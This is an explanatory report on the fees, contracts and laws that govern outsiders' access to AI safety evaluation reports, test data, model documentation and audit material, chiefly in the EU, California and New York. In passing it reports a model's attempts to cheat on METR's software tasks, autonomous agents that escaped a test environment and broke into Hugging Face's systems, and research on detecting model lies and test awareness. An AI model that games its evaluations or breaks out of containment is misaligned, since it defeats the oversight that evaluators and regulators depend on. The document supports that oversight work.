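# Fees and access rights for AI safety evaluation data, documentation and audit material

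## What is being asked for, who holds it, and what a fee can cover

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who run them. The tests produce reports, data, technical descriptions and auditors' papers. Journalists, university researchers and professional auditors often want to read this material because it is the main evidence for a company's claim that a model is safe. Whether they can read it, and what they must pay, depends on company policy, contract and statute.

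In most countries no general law obliges a private developer to hand over its safety files, so it may refuse, set a price or attach conditions unless a specific duty applies. Each such duty covers only certain documents, requesters or countries. For example, the EU's Code of Practice has a free-access rule for some outside evaluators (people or bodies, independent of the developer, that test its models or check its claims). The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps providers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

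### The material

An evaluation report describes how testers checked a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and what they found. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published one in June 2026 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). METR tried to estimate the length of software task that the model could complete half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

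Anyone who wants to check a choice like that needs the questions, tasks, model outputs and scores behind the report. This test data can be bulky. The archive behind *Lumen-bench* (2026), a study of how safely language models use software tools in different languages, contains 194,400 model sessions. Developers sometimes share such records privately. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave outside reviewers the records of its own test runs before it released its gpt-oss models, and changed its method after their comments.

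Model documentation is the technical description of a model (its design, training, energy use and limits) that a developer keeps for regulators, customers or the public. The AI Act's list of contents, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes the computing power used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Published documentation can be much less detailed. OpenAI's public "system card" for its o3 and o4-mini models names the sources of their training data only in broad terms: the public internet, partner companies, users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on openness, gave this description a score of zero in its *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

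Audit material is an auditor's report on a developer and the working papers and evidence behind it. In May 2026, METR published its outside review of one section of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models (METR, 2026). Anyone can read the review, but much of the evidence is not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists as evidence a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that the public version omits, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

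Access to the model itself is a separate thing from any document about it. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI let METR query the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. An outsider can also get documents without the model. In the summer of 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. They could not query the main model involved, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

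### Black-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an outsider can send inputs to a model and see only its outputs, as anyone using a chatbot does. White-box access also lets them see the weights (the numbers that training sets) and activations (the values that pass through the network while it works), and train the model further. Grey-box access lies in between and might include, for example, the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines these types of access with the amount of written information an evaluator receives. Its lowest level pairs black-box access with minimal information, and its highest pairs white-box access with comprehensive information.

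How much an outsider loses by having only black-box access depends on the task. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the depth of access, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. Queries and computing power mattered more than depth for estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, but depth was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another. For spotting lies by four large language models, the first step into the internals was crucial. The first two experiments used small models that the researchers had built for the purpose, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems. Still, they matter for fees, because a discount on queries is a real concession when more queries can make up for shallow access, but otherwise an auditor who is refused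 deeper access cannot make up for it by spending more.

Black-box access to a released model has a public price list, but white-box access generally does not. Brundage and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside access to the most advanced systems "remains dependent on developer discretion".

### Three holders

A developer, an outside evaluator and a public authority may all hold the same evaluation report. The choice of whom to ask determines which law applies to the request.

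A private developer needs no special reason to keep a document to itself, and trade secret law, copyright and contract all strengthen its position. Trade secret law lets a company sue people who take or leak information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is something the company takes reasonable steps to protect. Copyright gives the company control over copying and republishing its text, but not over the facts in it, so a journalist who lawfully obtains a report may give its figures in her own words. Day to day, developers rely mostly on contracts, because they can require people to sign their terms before getting access.

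The worry about secrets has some basis. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders can use even ordinary query access to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train a rival on its outputs. But the sensitive parts may be the ones an outsider most needs. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to judging a model's risk (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, 2026).

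Developers use this freedom. ITPro reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that Anthropic declined to give the institute, a government body, its Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release in September 2026, although it had given access to similar US bodies. A company can refuse a newspaper in the same way.

Developers more often attach conditions to access than refuse it outright. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four groups of assessors and said they could receive source code, training and evaluation data, and technical documentation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. According to Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the four, Apollo Research, accepted that OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical feasibility,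 security or intellectual property, and that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo's researchers can speak with. Political promises have not changed the legal position much. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed in September 2026, includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how the reviews should work, and Reuters found no agreed standards or legislation that do.

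An outside evaluator usually holds the material on the developer's terms. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published go further, treating an evaluator's own results as OpenAI's confidential information if they came from a model that is not yet public. The evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research, but needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. One excerpt ends the duty of confidence after two years, except for trade secrets. An evaluator may therefore refuse a request for the underlying evidence whatever the fee offered, because it has no right to sell it.

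These terms do not always affect what is published. METR reported that it did not change its conclusions or tone after OpenAI reviewed the GPT-5.6 Sol report. It also acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

The third holder is a public authority, a body that must by law answer requests for environmental information (a few private bodies with public functions also count). Governments now hold a fair amount of AI safety material. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Developers that sign the Code of Practice send the EU's AI Office a safety and security report, called a Model Report, on each of their most advanced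 models. Once a public authority has a copy, the developer can no longer decide alone whether to keep it secret, because laws on access to official records apply, with their own exemptions and fee rules.

An authority can only release documents it holds. Under the Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form*, developers give some items unprompted to companies that build products on the model. They give the items meant for the AI Office or national regulators only after a request that states its legal basis and purpose. If no regulator has asked for an item, there may be no official copy to request.

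### Four charges and one invented request

An access fee is any sum a requester must pay to see, copy or use material, including the price of querying a model. The term covers four different charges, which a hypothetical example helps to distinguish. Suppose someone holds a 600-page electronic file on one AI model. Staff need 12 hours to find the pages and 8 more to redact them. A journalist, a university researcher and a commercial auditor each request the file. The holder's work is the same for all three, so any difference in price must come from the rules or the holder's own choice.

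Copying costs cover making and sending the duplicate. They would be noticeable for 600 sheets of paper but close to nothing for electronic pages.

Staff time is the main cost. If a request takes 12 hours of searching and 8 of redaction, the holder can charge for 12 hours under a rule that covers only searching, 20 under a rule that covers both, and none under a rule that covers neither. Giving access to a model also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues note that employees have to set up the safeguards and oversee longer evaluations, and that those with the right experience may not be available.

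A licence is permission to use the material, and its price need not reflect the cost of supplying the material. The journalist who reports the file's findings in her own words will rarely need a licence, but the auditor who wants to reproduce 40 pages in a paid report for a client probably will. A developer could send all three the file for free and still forbid the auditor from reproducing those pages.

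Developers charge for the computing used to query a model. They bill by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. In September 2026 Google's list price for Gemini 3.8 Flash was $0.75 per million tokens read and $3.75 per million written, according to *RealityBench* (2026), a test of how well models document physical work. Repeating the experiments in *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures whether models notice that they are being tested, cost $2,627, even with a bulk discount on some of the queries. None of the three people asking for the 600-page file would owe this charge for the documents alone, but the researcher would owe it for rerunning the tests described in them. Developers can waive the charge, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* records that OpenAI, Anthropic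 and xAI have all given METR access and tokens.

Environmental information law matters here because it has developed rules on what a holder may charge for information of public concern. It is based on the 1998 Aarhus Convention, which gives members of the public a right to ask public authorities for information on the environment. The convention and the EU law that implements it allow no more than a reasonable charge for supplying that information, and courts and regulators have had more than two decades to argue about which costs this includes. AI evaluation has no comparable history of fee disputes. The law also covers some AI material directly, since a model's energy use and the emissions from the data centres that run it can count as environmental information. But its duties fall mostly on public authorities, so a developer that holds the only copy of a file can usually ignore them.

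## What developers must publish at no charge

If the law requires a developer to publish a document on an open website, anyone can read it for free. The developer pays once to write and redact the text, and each further reader costs it almost nothing. The journalist, the university researcher and the commercial auditor in the invented request would pay no search fees either, though the auditor might still need a licence to reprint long passages.

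The EU and California already require AI developers to publish information, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. None of these laws sets or expressly forbids a charge to readers, but charging is hard to reconcile with a duty to publish. A developer covered by the California law must publish "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, and a report behind a paywall would be unlikely to meet that test. It is less clear whether a free report would meet it if readers first had to give a name and email address.

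These duties mostly cover summaries, however. The 600-page file behind a summary goes to a regulator or stays with the developer.

| Duty | Who gets the fuller version | What the public gets | Rule on price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53: technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request; downstream firms get a shorter list | Nothing | None |
| AI Act, Article 53: training content | Nobody, under this duty | A summary on an official template | None |
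| Code of Practice, Measure 10.2: Model Reports | The AI Office | A summary, if publication is necessary | None |
| California's SB 53: risk assessments | Nobody outside the company | A summary, with redactions | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027: risk assessments | Nobody outside the company | A summary, with redactions | None for readers; large developers fund the regulator |

### The EU's AI Act

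Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results. It must give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request, but journalists and researchers have no right to it.

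The Act requires more documentation for models that pose what it calls systemic risk, meaning that they are capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. Providers of these models must also describe their evaluation strategies and results in detail, under a section of Annex XI reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference website on the Act.

Downstream providers, the companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, are entitled to less information. The list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters (weights) and licence, and the type and origin of its training data, but not evaluation results or energy use.

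*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Oliver and Bommasani, states who each item of documentation is for. Only the AI Office gets the exact number of parameters, while national authorities and downstream firms get a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. The energy used in training goes to the AI Office and national authorities but not to downstream firms. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the documentation but does not require them to.

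Article 53 requires developers to publish only one document, a summary of the content used to train the model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* states that the summary is meant to make training content more transparent, so that copyright holders and others with legitimate interests can enforce their rights. The summary may help a novelist find out whether a company trained on her books, but it does not include safety test results.

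Providers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if their licence lets anyone use, modify and share the model, and if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. They must still publish the training summary, and they lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. Recital 103, which guides interpretation of the Act, says the open-source exceptions do not cover components that a company sells or otherwise makes money from. A provider that starts charging for an open model may therefore have to start documenting it for regulators and downstream firms.

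Measure 10.2 of the Code of Practice, in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), also commits signatories whose models pose systemic risk to publishing summarised versions of their Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove material to protect their security measures and sensitive commercial information.

The condition in Measure 10.2 significantly limits the duty to publish because the developer is the first to judge whether publication is necessary. It could conclude in good faith that the AI Office's copy is enough, and the public would then get nothing. An outsider who disagreed would have to argue without having seen the report. The measure also binds only signatories. The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but not Meta. The Commission notes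 that xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

### Charging downstream firms for documentation

Nothing in Article 53, Annex XII or the code's transparency chapter expressly stops a provider from charging a downstream firm for documentation. Elsewhere in the code, Measure 3.5 gives some outside evaluators free access to models. A provider could argue that it may charge for documentation because the transparency chapter has no similar wording.

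The argument that providers may charge downstream firms for documentation is probably weak. Article 53 requires providers to make the documentation available, subject to the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, but does not list payment as a condition. The code also expects signatories to give downstream firms the documentation meant for them without waiting for a request, and to answer requests for additional necessary information within 14 days, save in exceptional circumstances, which are unlikely to include non-payment. Downstream firms need the information to meet their own obligations under the Act, so a fee high enough to deter them would defeat the purpose of the rule. A modest charge for an unusually heavy request might be allowed, but neither the Act nor the code settles the point.

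A separate fee for documentation would make little difference to most existing customers, since a provider can raise the price of the model instead. It would matter more to a small company still comparing models, because Article 53 also covers firms that only intend to integrate one.

None of the three people in the invented request is a downstream provider. A newspaper could become one by planning to build its own research tool on the model, but it would still receive no evaluation results. Oliver and Bommasani note that recipients of the documentation must respect its confidentiality, so the newspaper's reporters could not simply print it.

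### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is closer to what a safety researcher wants, because it requires developers to publish some information about their tests. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

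Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers only basic matters such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a framework that describes how they manage such risks. A developer may put all the information for the transparency report in a system card, which many companies already publish with a new model.

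The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, a serious crime or cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A developer could comply without publishing anything about bias, privacy or energy use.

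Under SB 53, developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, so that readers have some idea of what is missing. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which preserves the evidence in case the state investigates. But the law does not require them to send the full assessment to anyone.

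Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The public cannot request these summaries because the law exempts them from the California Public Records Act. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model to others, and giving the model to an evaluator does not count as release. A company could therefore use a powerful model in-house for months without publishing a transparency report on it.

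A journalist who finds a published summary too vague can do little about it, because only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is a more useful protection, but a short, accurate summary can leave out a lot without violating it.

New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) sets the start date at 1 January 2027. It uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and has the same rules on published summaries, redactions and the five-year retention period. It also exempts the summaries on internal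 use from the state's freedom of information law.

The two laws differ in their penalties and oversight. New York's penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Its new office for overseeing AI developers may also consider additional publication requirements, so the public could eventually get more than the statute now guarantees. Large developers, not readers, will pay for that office through a levy divided in proportion to the developers' shares.

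Under both laws, all three requesters would get the published summary for free, but none could demand the 600-page file, even for a fee. At the start of 2027, Illinois's SB 315 will add independent audits to similar duties, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### How much developers publish

The training summary is the easiest duty to check because it produces one identifiable document per model. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (March 2026) assessed five summaries, mostly from open-source developers. They found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although the duty had applied since August 2025. The Commission could not yet enforce the duty, and they suspected that companies were taking advantage of this.

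Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and by early December the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 80 summaries. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* has so far graded 64 of them from A+ to F on transparency and on usefulness. Six earned an A or A+ for transparency, all from four European developers: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha. All 14 graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic got a D+ for usefulness.

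AIAL also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. One of them is GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that METR evaluated. AIAL calls this list preliminary, and its grades are its own judgements, not legal findings. It says finding the summaries was the hardest part of the work, because providers follow no consistent practice on where to put them. Summaries that are this hard to find are not much use to a reporter on a deadline, even if they are free.

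A broader measure of openness is less encouraging. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from data sources and computing power to the effects of a model after release. They asked companies to submit reports on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six that did not. The average score was about 40, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

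Part of the fall may come from how the test was run rather than from companies disclosing less. Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators for 2025 and added new companies, and they note that companies that put more effort into the exercise tend to score higher. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers in 2025, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

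The index found that companies test their flagship models extensively and usually publish the results, but often say too little about their methods for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 183 sources from after release, 152 of which came entirely from third parties. It scores each for its coverage of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour behind data and content moderation. It also draws on interviews with developers.

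The developers' own reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Academics and nonprofits covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously, so their free research can partly make up for a thin company report on those subjects. But Reuel and colleagues point out that only the developer can report with authority on matters such as the origin of its data and its training infrastructure. Developers told them that such disclosures were often a low priority unless they helped sell a product or met a legal requirement.

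That study leaves out most safety testing in the sense used here. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations by groups such as METR and the UK institute from their figures because those mainly cover risks such as biological weapons. The study is good evidence that developers publish little without a legal or commercial reason, but this exclusion makes it weak evidence about the quality of reports on dangerous abilities.

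The nonprofit Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed the public documentation of 13 organisations and observed that voluntary commitments and recent legislation increasingly focus on disclosure that is not made public. It found that the public knows more than before about how people use AI, but not about how common harms and serious incidents are.

### What a reader cannot check without the test data

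Free summaries may be enough for readers who want to know what a company claims, but they are less adequate for readers who want to know whether the claims are true. Those who consider summaries sufficient argue that developers face penalties for misleading statements, outsiders can test a released model themselves, and few readers would work through thousands of test records.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a public report states that a model solved 18 of 60 hacking tasks, or 30%, and the developer's own rules call for stronger safeguards at 40%. An auditor with the test data might find that 12 of the 42 failures happened because the test computer crashed. Leaving those tasks out raises the score to 18 of 48, or 37.5%. If the auditor reran them and the model solved 7 of the 12, the score would be 25 of 60, or about 42%, which is above the threshold. Every figure in the original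 report would have been accurate, but readers could not have found the problem from a summary.

A high score can mislead too. A developer might report that its model refuses 98% of a set of dangerous requests. If those requests, or close variants, were in the training data, the model may have learned to refuse that particular set and little else. To check, the auditor needs the requests and a way to search the training data for them. The training summary required by the EU won't help, because it describes kinds and sources of content, not individual items. According to Wan and colleagues, no company adequately disclosed this overlap between test requests and training data.

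Scoring judgements raise the same difficulty. Readers know how much METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how cheating is treated only because METR published both figures. They would need the records of the model's runs to decide for themselves which attempts were cheating. SB 53 requires only a summary of results, so a developer in a similar position might comply by publishing a single figure, unless leaving out the other made its statement materially misleading.

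Outsiders can fill some of these gaps by testing the released model, but they will have to pay for their queries and may not be testing the version the developer evaluated. Developers often evaluate several versions before release, including some without the usual safeguards, and an outsider with an ordinary account cannot rerun a test on a version the company never sold.

If test questions are posted on the open web, later models may train on them, and the test stops measuring what it was meant to measure. Some questions about weapons or hacking would also be dangerous to publish. These are good reasons to keep test data off public websites, but not to withhold it from an auditor who agrees to keep it confidential. A right of access would help such an auditor more than a duty to publish would, but neither Article 53 nor the two state laws provide that right.

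## Legal rights to free access for outside evaluators and researchers

The closest thing to a right of free access for people who test AI models is in the EU's Code of Practice. Measure 3.5, on monitoring models after release, is part of the code's Safety and Security Chapter. Under this measure, developers that sign the chapter commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators "adequate free access" to their models that pose systemic risk.

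Two EU laws also provide some access. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model for its own evaluations, which independent experts may carry out. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, lets researchers obtain data from the largest platforms and search engines. Article 40 became relevant to AI developers in August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine.

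### What Measure 3.5 covers

An evaluator chosen under Measure 3.5 can test the most capable version of the model on the market. Developers often sell several versions, and the measure applies to each systemic risk separately, so studies of hacking and manipulation may need different versions. The evaluator can also read the model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) if they are available.

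The developer must also provide the version with the fewest safety mitigations. This may be a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. If an ordinary model refuses to write code for a cyberattack, the evaluator cannot tell whether it is capable of doing so. Users often find ways around refusals, and testing a helpful-only model gives a better idea of what they could then get.

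The developer can provide access through an API (a connection that lets the evaluator's software query the model), on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights.

Developers choose the evaluators but must publish their criteria for assessing applications. They can set different criteria and security measures for each model version, so a helpful-only version may be harder to get. The chapter defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or managerially, and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. The journalist, the university researcher and the commercial auditor in the invented request could all meet that definition, although the auditor might not if the developer were one of its main clients. The journalist might still fail the developer's criteria if she had no experience of testing models.

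Measure 3.5 also says that developers may use the test results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk. They may not train their models on the evaluator's questions or the model's answers without permission, since that would spoil the test for later use.

Developers also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. For example, a developer may not sue evaluators or close their accounts because their findings are embarrassing. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse users' data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

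Under that procedure, the developer can delay publication for at most 30 business days after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only when exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. These terms are much better for evaluators than those in the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, which require its written approval before an evaluator publishes. OpenAI has signed the code, so it would break its commitment if it used such a clause to block findings made with Measure 3.5 access.

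### Where a developer could still charge

Meta has not signed the code, so Measure 3.5 does not stop it from charging evaluators its normal prices. The AI Office can check whether signatories keep their commitments, but the measure gives rejected evaluators no right of appeal and no way to recover their costs.

Signatories also have some room to charge, because the chapter does not define "adequate". Suppose a researcher's tests need $2,600 worth of queries and the developer gives her $1,000 in free credit. She pays the other $1,600 herself unless the AI Office persuades the developer that its credit is too small. The developer might argue that $1,000 is enough for most studies, and nothing in the measure clearly contradicts that. The chapter is just as vague about the number of evaluators, so a company that gave generous access to three and charged everyone else could argue that three was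 adequate.

"Free" is less ambiguous. It most naturally means free of charge, so access would hardly be free if a developer billed a chosen evaluator for every token. But free access could still come with limits on the number or speed of queries, which may push an evaluator in a hurry towards a paid account.

Developers do not have to give free access to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter was published. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other reason to think it riskier.

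This exemption could cover many of the cheaper models that developers release alongside their flagships. A weaker model is unlikely to have abilities that the stronger one lacks, so the exemption makes sense if the purpose is to find new dangers, but less so for a researcher who wants to know how well the safeguards work on the model most people use. The developer decides whether the exemption applies, but must justify the decision to the AI Office in its Model Report.

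Measure 3.5 also covers only the model, so a developer could charge for its test data or refuse to share it. For example, an evaluator can run her own hacking test, but she has no right under the measure to see the records of the developer's test. The measure would not entitle the three people in the invented request to any of the 600 pages.

### Evaluators who test a model before release

Appendix 3.5 of the same chapter covers evaluations that developers must arrange as part of the full risk assessment before release. Developers must use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similarly safe or they cannot find any despite searching early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days.

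The appendix requires developers to give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, but it does not use the word "free" or specify who pays the evaluators' salaries. It refers to Appendix 3.4 for the details, which include "adequate compute budgets", with enough computing to run long tests and repeat them. A developer that billed the evaluator for that computing would not be providing a budget in any ordinary sense. Evaluators therefore probably get free access to the model before release, although this is an inference from the word "budgets" and not an express promise.

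The word "free" appears in Measure 3.5 but not in Appendix 3.5. The two provisions work differently, which can explain the omission, though a developer might argue that the drafters left the word out to allow fees. Measure 3.5 covers evaluators who apply for access to a product on sale, so it makes sense to say that they need not pay. Under Appendix 3.5, the developer needs the evaluators to complete its own risk assessment. If it asked them to pay and they refused, it would struggle to show that it had searched properly for evaluators.

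Pre-release evaluators are also entitled to more information. Appendix 3.4 lists the developer's instructions to the model, relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results, as appropriate for the risk and the method. This includes the test data that Measure 3.5 leaves out. In return, the evaluators must agree to protect commercially confidential information. Measure 3.5 limits retaliation and publication delays, but Appendix 3.5 does not repeat those limits. A pre-release evaluator may therefore get the material for free but have less freedom to publish what it shows.

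The AI Office can check some of this. The Model Report must describe the access and resources that outside evaluators received, unless the developer arranges for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

### How much access is adequate

The chapter does define "appropriate", a related word that it applies to many of the developer's other duties. Something is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues matched their three levels of access to these three standards.

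| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions and chains of thought | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning (further training) and the probabilities of possible next words | Adds detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
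| AL3 | Adds full access to the model's internals | Adds full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum for the most advanced models under the code. AL1 might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, while a large jump in abilities might call for AL2. They recommend AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation, or when technical tools can protect the developer's secrets.

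One interpretation of the pre-release rules is based on Measure 3.5. It is that if developers must provide helpful-only model versions and chains of thought after release, they probably need to do so before release too, since the security risks and operating costs are likely similar. The same reasoning supports free queries before release.

The difference between AL1 and AL2 can change how much free access an evaluator needs. Suppose she wants to know how often a model picks a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question, and the true rate is 10%. If she can only sample answers, she needs about 900 queries to bring the standard error (the uncertainty from sampling) down to one percentage point. With n queries, the standard error is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / n. If she can see the probability the model gives to each answer, a single query shows her the 10%. An allowance of 500 free queries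 would therefore be too small if she could only sample answers, but plenty if she could see the probabilities. The reduction in queries is much smaller for long tasks such as hacking, where she has to watch the model work through many steps.

Evaluators have often had less access than AL1 would give them. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days that the code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. A week is enough to run existing tests but rarely enough to design new ones, or to find out whether a failure came from the model or a bug.

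The levels are outside researchers' interpretation of the code, and the AI Office can read it differently. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public information, so developers may have given more access privately. Practice has also changed since they wrote in January 2026. OpenAI's November agreements with four groups of assessors allow for access to source code and training data, which goes beyond the information in AL2. If the state of the art advances in this way, developers may find it harder to argue that a small allowance of black-box queries is adequate.

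### Evaluations by the European Commission

Article 92 of the AI Act legally binds signatories and non-signatories alike. The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if it cannot otherwise get enough information to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Providers that refuse a request for access face fines.

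*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the practical details. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission can ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also set a minimum speed for the model's responses, so a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow to be useful.

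The regulation does not specify who pays, but it requires providers to ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation, and a large bill for queries could be such a constraint. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's activity where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. Without those logs, the provider would find it hard to charge for queries. The provider will probably cover the cost of supplying access, and the Commission will probably pay any experts it hires.

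The Commission can choose those experts through an open call, from a standing list, directly from the scientific panel or through a procedure under the EU's budget rules. When it judges an expert's independence, it must take into account any contracts with the provider or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could be awkward for established evaluators, because the most experienced tend to have access agreements with several developers. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but a provider can object to an expert it thinks lacks independence.

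Article 92 does not help an outsider who only wants to see a file, and none of the three people in the hypothetical request can order an evaluation. If the Commission appointed the university researcher as an expert, she might get deep access at no charge, but she would have to keep the provider's business secrets and could not use the appointment to write an independent paper on her findings.

### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

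The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to share data with researchers who study systemic risks such as threats to elections or public health. This gives researchers more control over the questions they ask.

Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, describes two routes to company data under the EU Digital Services Act in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Under Article 40(12), researchers who meet certain conditions apply directly to the company for data that is already public, such as posts. Under Article 40(4), a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator vets researchers who want data that the company holds privately, then sends the company a formal request on their behalf.

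Under Article 40(4), a regulator vets applicants and decides who gets access and how much, whereas Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice leaves both decisions to the developer. The company can object to an Article 40(4) request if it does not have the data or if sharing it would create significant security problems.

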